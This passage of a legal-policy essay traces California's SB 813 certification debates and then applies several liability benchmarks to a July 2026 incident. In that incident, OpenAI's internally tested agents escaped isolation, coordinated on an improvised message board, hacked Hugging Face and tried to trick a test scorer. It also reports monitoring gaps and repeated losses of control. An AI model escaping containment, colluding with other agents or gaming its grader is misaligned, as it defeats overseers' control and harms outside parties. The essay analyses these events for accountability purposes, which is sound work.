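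Developers have accepted part of the case for outside standards. Anthropic's policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments "are adequate". OpenAI's leaders have called for shared standards so that caution does not put companies at a disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They proposed to base capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but nobody outside the company can verify the figures it has published. A body that sets minimum standards should be able to run such measurements itself.

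The minimum requirements would have to stay low enough for the body to justify each one, and most of the public's protection would still depend on what developers did beyond them. Developers could change these additional methods as quickly as they do now, as long as they still met the minimum.

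## California's SB 813 and the weight of a private standard

Private organisations independent of the developers could also write the minimum precautions. California's legislature considered this idea for a year and a half in SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. The March 2025 version would have protected a developer from most injury claims if a private body had certified its model. The version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 removed that protection and treated an audit only as relevant evidence. The debate was about compensation, but a criminal court would also have to decide how far to defer to a standard that no public body had written.

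### Regulatory markets

The idea behind the bill comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve them. Each company must hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

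This arrangement suits a field in which governments struggle to hire experts, but a company may choose a lenient regulator. The government's main protection is to measure outcomes. This is feasible for common accidents but much harder for rare catastrophes, because a lenient regulator could go years without a disaster through luck.

SB 813 would have made certification voluntary. Certifiers would have had to attract developers that could operate without certification, and protection in court was one way to make a certificate worth buying.

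### The 2025 certification shield

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the bill's 26 March 2025 version. Under it, the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for testing models and checking that developers followed best practice. The attorney general would have judged the plan but could not have modified it, so the certifiers would largely have written the standards.

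Certification was an affirmative defence, so a defendant that proved it was certified would win even if it had been careless. The defence covered claims for personal injury and property damage, unless the defendant had committed intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield".

The committee's analysis gives the example of certified software for self-driving cars. A company installs the software in its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the developer liable.

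Consumer groups and industry both opposed this version. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a good standard, and that a poor one should not deprive injured people of their rights. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that a developer would keep its protection even after the certifier began to withdraw the certificate. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies such as ISO and worried that the new certifiers would get too little input from industry. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers.

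A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought independent experts could keep up with AI better than a government agency. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, itself included, were likely to qualify as certifiers. Legislators had reason to be wary of a sponsor that might gain the power to grant immunity, though its interest in the bill does not discredit its arguments. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also cautioned legislators against creating expectations too early about who should certify companies.

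### From a defence to a presumption

McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and the committee approved the bill by ten votes to none. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the next version, under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Companies that only used the model would no longer have been protected. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

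The presumption of care would have given developers little extra protection, because it could be rebutted by contrary evidence. A person who sues for negligence already has to prove with evidence that the defendant was careless.

The same words would be much more valuable to a company relying on a procedures defence, where the burden of proof is reversed and falls on the company. Anyone who copies such a rule from civil into criminal law should check who bears the burden in each.

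### The commission California did not create

By January 2026 McNerney had dropped the presumption and added a state body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have designated the certifiers, now called independent verification organisations, and compared their standards. The organisations would still have set the certification requirements. Fathom cited the private board that writes American accounting standards as a successful precedent. TechNet's complaint that the framework "lacks clear incentives" was reasonable, because certification no longer gave a developer any stated advantage in court. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

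In June McNerney gave the commission itself the job of writing standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists seven members: two from businesses that build or use AI, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the head of the state accountancy board and the attorney general. The commission would have written one set of standards for compliance with state law and a stricter set for developers that wanted to show they did more. Omidyar Network, which supported the bill, described it in terms close to Hadfield and Clark's, with the state setting outcomes and independent experts verifying them.

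The Chamber of Commerce replied that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This objection is fair for a commission covering all of AI, but weaker for one covering only frontier models. The Chamber also asked whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation, and whether the commission would have to follow California's usual public notice and comment rules. Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the governor would appoint most of the members. McNerney agreed to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one member each.

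In the same set of amendments, he accepted the clause on the weight of an audit, which became part of the Act. Legislators removed the commission in August, perhaps because of its cost. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and analyses, includes an official estimate that the commission's ongoing costs would probably reach tens of millions of dollars.

| Version | Who would choose the standard | Effect in court |
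|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Private certifiers, under minimum rules from the attorney general | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Private certifiers, designated by a state commission | None stated |
| July 2026 | The commission, with proposals from outside experts | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
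| The Act, September 2026 | Private organisations propose their own methods, and working groups help to identify standards | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### The enacted scheme

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations. An applicant must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it will assess. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations.

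The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and report their findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose one another's weak arguments, but they share an interest in avoiding expensive requirements. The Act does not specify how many seats each side gets or require anyone to represent the public. The agency need only consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate", whereas the abandoned commission would have given both groups voting seats.

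Legislators also changed the independence rules late in the process. The 24 August version barred a verification organisation from any financial dependence on the company it assessed, which might have ruled out relying on client fees. The 26 August version allowed fees at market rates, as long as they did not depend on the result. Verification organisations might not exist without fees, but one that relies on fees and proposes its own methods has a reason not to make them demanding.

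Verification organisations do not have to describe their methods in an annual report until at least 12 months after designation, so if the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the first reports will not be due before 2029. The 2025 bill let the attorney general revoke a designation when new technology made a certifier's methods obsolete. The Act does not list obsolete methods as a ground for suspension, although "failures to adhere to appropriate standards" might cover them.

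By the end of August, the official analysis listed only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance, and no consumer group. Anthropic supported the bill because verification organisations could test the models themselves and "check the homework" of developers. OpenAI wanted a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, which probably made it easier for likely defendants to accept.

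### "Relevant to, but not conclusive of"

Section 8898.4 applies when somebody claims that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. If an audit "has been performed" under an identified standard, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer cannot win just by producing an audit. The section also provides that the Act does not "establish liability solely for failure to comply with a standard", which means a claimant must show more than noncompliance.

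The wording makes it relevant whether an audit was performed but does not mention the result, though a court would presumably want to know whether the developer passed. It also refers to an "identified" standard, but the Act does not require anyone to publish a list. The Business Software Alliance complained that this would create uncertainty in lawsuits. It is unclear whether a method that a verification organisation proposed in its application would count as identified.

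Another difficulty is that the Act defines a covered AI audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. This definition may exclude direct tests of how a model behaves, which Anthropic considered the main reason to have verification organisations. A judge could still admit such tests under the ordinary rules of evidence.

The Consumer Attorneys argued in 2025 that courts could already consider compliance with standards, so the clause may change little. It may mainly stop judges from treating an audit as either irrelevant or decisive. The 2025 versions referred to "a civil action", while the Act refers only to "an action", which might include a prosecution. The Business Software Alliance read the clause as a rule for civil cases, and legislators probably did too.

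### What each side gains and loses

In the committee's self-driving car example, the family could now sue both companies. The developer could show the jury its audit, and the family could show that the fleet's owner had noticed the problems and kept operating the cars. This is much fairer than the result under the March 2025 version.

The family might still struggle to find out what the audit involved. The Act does not require developers to publish audits, and the verification organisations' annual reports need only summarise their methods and may leave out trade secrets. The organisations must keep the omitted material for five years. The 2025 bill would have made certifiers keep all documents about their work for ten years, which would have been more useful in a slow case.

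The developer loses certainty, because it could pay for a thorough audit, fix everything the auditor found and still lose in court. The Business Software Alliance also feared that voluntary audits would become expected, because a claimant's lawyer could ask why the developer had not had one. A frontier developer could easily meet that expectation, but a small company building on somebody else's model might struggle to.

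The jury gets a private standard to compare the developer with, but no guidance on how much weight to give it. Jurors might assume that a state-designated organisation applies state-approved standards. The agency must say on its website that it does not endorse any AI system, but jurors are unlikely to have read this. The judge should tell them who wrote the standard, who paid for the audit and whether the audit covered the cause of the harm.

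Treating the audit only as evidence should also improve the standards. The Judiciary Committee's analysis warned of a race to the bottom, in which certifiers lower their requirements to attract clients. Fathom predicted a "race to the top" because verified developers would have a competitive advantage. A developer has good reason to buy the least demanding certificate if they all give the same immunity. When a certificate is only evidence, a demanding one is worth more because opposing lawyers will find it harder to discredit. This works only if the opposing side can afford an expert who can tell a demanding certificate from a lax one, and a prosecutor is more likely to be able to than a bereaved family.

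California's rule would suit a British AI offence when a private organisation has proposed the standard and the defendant has paid for the assessment. Parliament could avoid the gaps in the wording with a clause such as:

*In deciding whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, the court must consider any independent assessment of its precautions or models, including the result, the methods used and who paid. The assessment is not conclusive.*

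A good assessment could still do much to prove the defence. If outsiders had spent six weeks attacking the barrier around a developer's test computers and the developer had fixed every weakness they found, a jury would probably need strong contrary evidence to find that precaution unreasonable.

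## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach judged by each benchmark

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No prosecutor has charged OpenAI or any other company with a crime over the breach, and the offence applied to it here is hypothetical. OpenAI has published enough about its precautions that several benchmarks can be applied to the same facts.

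### What happened

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the training exercises. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

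| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about the agents' activity, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service, and agents restore their message board and internet access |
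| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The agents also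 got into four accounts on other services and into OpenAI's own research systems. The financial loss is unclear, and Slabe notes that outsiders cannot tell whether a company that does not sue has recovered its losses privately.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the test ran in a "highly isolated environment". It had left off the safeguards it uses for public products because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack. In August it added that it had tested the barrier around the agents, but that the agents had got past it by combining several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests.

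OpenAI also conceded in its August blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". This is a stronger admission of fault than the technical report it published the same day, which says only that the signals "could have".

OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and is writing clearer rules on who can stop a test or approve a restart. These changes may not have fully worked. California alleges that another agent escaped during training on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours. OpenAI's August rules gave staff only 30 minutes to check whether a top-priority alert was false.

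California's attorney general made the allegation in a civil lawsuit filed on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

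### Would the offence apply?

If an offence based on Slabe's model had been in force in July 2026 and the court had jurisdiction, the prosecution would first have had to prove harm above a threshold. Slabe gives no figure for that threshold. If Parliament had adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, the prosecution would have failed at this step. The rest of this comparison assumes a much lower threshold.

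The prosecution would also have to prove that OpenAI had "deployed" the system. Slabe's definition includes using a system inside the company, but OpenAI could argue that testing a research prototype is not using it. Slabe clearly meant to cover this incident, so a statute should mention testing explicitly.

OpenAI would have to prove that its precautions had been reasonable, whatever the agents were trying to do. OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

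### The six bribery principles

The bribery principles, once rewritten for a frontier developer, explicitly cover internal testing. To follow them, OpenAI would have had to assess the danger of its hacking tests in writing, check how a model behaved before giving it new access, and make sure warnings reached people who could act on them. But the principles would not have specified how strong the barrier had to be or whether OpenAI had to switch on its monitors.

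OpenAI could show some effort under these principles. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which is proportionate, though it misjudged which work that was. It also had a board committee on safety and an internal group to advise on severe risks.

Communication was OpenAI's weakest point. Somebody at the company saw the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI did not do much better on review, because it repaired the service and restarted the tests before it understood what the agents' behaviour meant for containment.

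A court would need to know whether anyone assessed the risk in writing before the restart, and whether that person knew about the 27 June alert. OpenAI's defence would be very weak without a careful assessment, but if one had concluded that the repairs were enough, the company could argue that it had followed the principles and made an honest mistake.

### A jury with rival experts

A jury can consider any precaution that bears on the harm, so it could clearly consider internal testing. But no criminal jury appears to have judged an AI developer's precautions, so OpenAI could not have learned from earlier verdicts what a jury would expect.

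The prosecution's expert would probably argue, much as California does in its lawsuit, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). The expert could add that OpenAI already had suitable monitors and did not use them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

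The defence expert would have some good replies. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during tests. The monitoring estimate describes OpenAI's system in August, after the company had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The estimate may therefore be weak evidence of what the monitors would have caught in July.

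The defence could also explain that nobody can measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. This justifies removing the refusals and the filters that block dangerous actions, but not leaving out the monitors, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not prevent the model from showing what it can do.

The alert of 27 June would probably matter most. It came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool OpenAI was already running, so the prosecution would not have to rely on hindsight or on technology that OpenAI built later. The jury would want to know who decided to let the test continue, what they knew about the events of May and whether they had the authority to stop it. Unless the answers were unexpectedly good, the jury would probably reject the defence.

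Experts could also suggest precautions that the written benchmarks do not name. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among them. OpenAI could have limited the effort an agent spent on one task, or told agents to stop and report when a task seemed impossible. Both would have been easy to adopt, though nobody has shown that they would have prevented the attack.

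### EN 18286

EN 18286 came too late to help either side much. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face. Before the breach, OpenAI could have read only a draft.

The standard would probably not have covered the test anyway. The Estonian standards body EVS (2026) summarises it as mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service only if the use is in the EU and for the system's intended purpose. A research prototype taking a hacking test would be unlikely to meet those conditions.

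A court might still borrow the draft's definition of corrective action, which is removing the cause of a failure and preventing it from happening again. OpenAI's repairs in early July did not meet this definition, since agents had a message board again by 8 July.

OpenAI could reply that its security management was already certified. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, cites certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The jury would need to find out whether the certificate covered the computers used for the test. Even if it did, it would be weak evidence that the barrier was strong enough for these agents.

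### The EU code's safety chapter

OpenAI had signed the EU code, although the AI Office could not yet enforce the duties behind it. The code covers testing more clearly than the AI Act does, because signatories promise safety measures and cybersecurity "along the entire model lifecycle" (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*).

However, the cybersecurity commitment concerns unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft of the model. It mainly protects the model from intruders, so it does little to address a model breaching another company's systems, as happened at Hugging Face.

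The commitment on safety measures fits the incident better, but it requires only "appropriate" measures that keep large-scale risks acceptable. The developer defines what is acceptable. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art, unless the developer can conclusively rule out such risks with a less advanced method. A prosecutor could argue that the monitors OpenAI was already using elsewhere were part of the state of the art. OpenAI could answer that a break-in exposing five customer datasets was not the large-scale harm the chapter addresses.

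OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the code, the Frontier Governance Framework, would support that answer. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. In it, OpenAI also states that models run in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted by default. OpenAI did restrict the connections, but the agents got past the restriction, and the framework sets no standard for how hard that should be.

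The code is clearest on reporting. If the Hugging Face break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it from 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in. The EU commissioner responsible has said that the companies reported incidents as the law requires, but OpenAI's blog posts do not give the date of its report. Even a prompt report would not prove that the earlier precautions were reasonable.

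### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The April 2025 edition, which was still in force in July, covers new deployments that might reach a dangerous level of ability, including "significant agents deployed only internally", but does not clearly cover a prototype that staff are only testing. OpenAI may choose to assess a model during development if it forecasts severe risks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so OpenAI itself would have decided whether its benchmark applied.

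If the framework did apply, it required several layers of security during the development of any model rated High in cybersecurity, including separated networks, regular test attacks on the company's own defences and staff on call day and night. Before a large-scale internal deployment, it also required safeguards against the model acting on its own to cause harm. OpenAI did not state in its public accounts how it had rated the research model. The framework does not define "large-scale", so it is unclear whether a test with 1,200 agents would count.

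On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert and assessed it, much as the framework's clause on security staff required, so OpenAI could claim to have followed that clause. But the staff reached the wrong conclusion, and OpenAI missed one of its best chances to stop the agents. The framework did not specify what should make staff stop a test.

The framework would help the prosecution more in showing that OpenAI could have foreseen the breach. The framework warned in 2025 that a model able to bypass isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to control every other risk, so OpenAI would struggle to convince a jury that nobody had imagined such an escape.

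But the framework is meant to prevent far larger harms, so OpenAI could have followed it fully and still allowed this break-in. The company said on 28 July that it would review the incident with its board's safety committee and the framework's advisory group. It has apparently not published their conclusions.

### Why the answers differ

| Benchmark | Did it cover the test? | What it required | Was this apparently done? | Main missing fact |
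|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six bribery principles, rewritten for AI | Yes | A written risk assessment, checks before new access, good communication and regular review | Partly, but early warnings did not reach the right people | Whether anyone assessed the risk in writing before the restart |
| Jury with rival experts | Yes | Reasonable precautions, which the jury would define at the trial | Probably not, mainly because of the alert on 27 June | Who let the test continue, and what they knew |
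| EN 18286 | Almost certainly not | A quality management system, mainly for high-risk products | Does not apply | Whether OpenAI's security certificate covered the test computers |
| EU code's safety chapter | Partly, though lawyers dispute how far the Act applies to testing | Appropriate safety measures, often state of the art, and incident reports | Unclear for the precautions, probably yes for the reports | Which risks OpenAI had judged acceptable |
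| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Unclear, and OpenAI would decide | Strong security for models rated High, and safeguards for large-scale internal use | Arguably, at least on paper | How OpenAI had rated the research model |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each benchmark covers. Independent experts wrote the EU code and OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, but both documents focus on a model's release and are vague about testing before it. One added sentence could have fixed this in either document. OpenAI tightened its monitoring rules in August, so a company can write stricter rules for itself once it has seen the danger.

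The benchmarks' ages explain some of the rest. EN 18286 came too late to matter. The Preparedness Framework was 15 months old and stated that even OpenAI's most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. The bribery principles date from 2011, but their advice to pass on warnings still applies.

The legal force of a text could change the verdict. If following the Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI a safe harbour, OpenAI might be acquitted because it had on-call staff and a tested barrier. The warnings of May and June would probably rebut a presumption like the one drafted for EN 18286. If compliance with the framework were only evidence, the jury would weigh it against those warnings.

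Who writes the benchmark still matters in two ways. OpenAI chose to define severe harm in terms of thousands of deaths, and it let its own advisory group decide unclear cases. An outside body would be less likely to do either, although the experts who drafted the EU code also let developers set their own limits on risk.

An AI safety institute could have written a more useful rule, such as requiring outsiders to attack the barrier before each new kind of test. OpenAI says it tested the barrier but doesn't say who did so or when, which a court could easily establish from the records. The rule might not have prevented the attack, because outsiders could have missed the same unknown flaws. It also would not have addressed the models' training, in which OpenAI had sometimes rewarded them for using methods it never intended.

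All these judgments depend heavily on what OpenAI has chosen to publish. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not investigate how staff handled the earlier warnings. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not released the instructions it gave the agents. California alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. These were not 80 successful attacks, and some came after July. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If managers knew about that before they restarted the tests, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that its precautions were reasonable.
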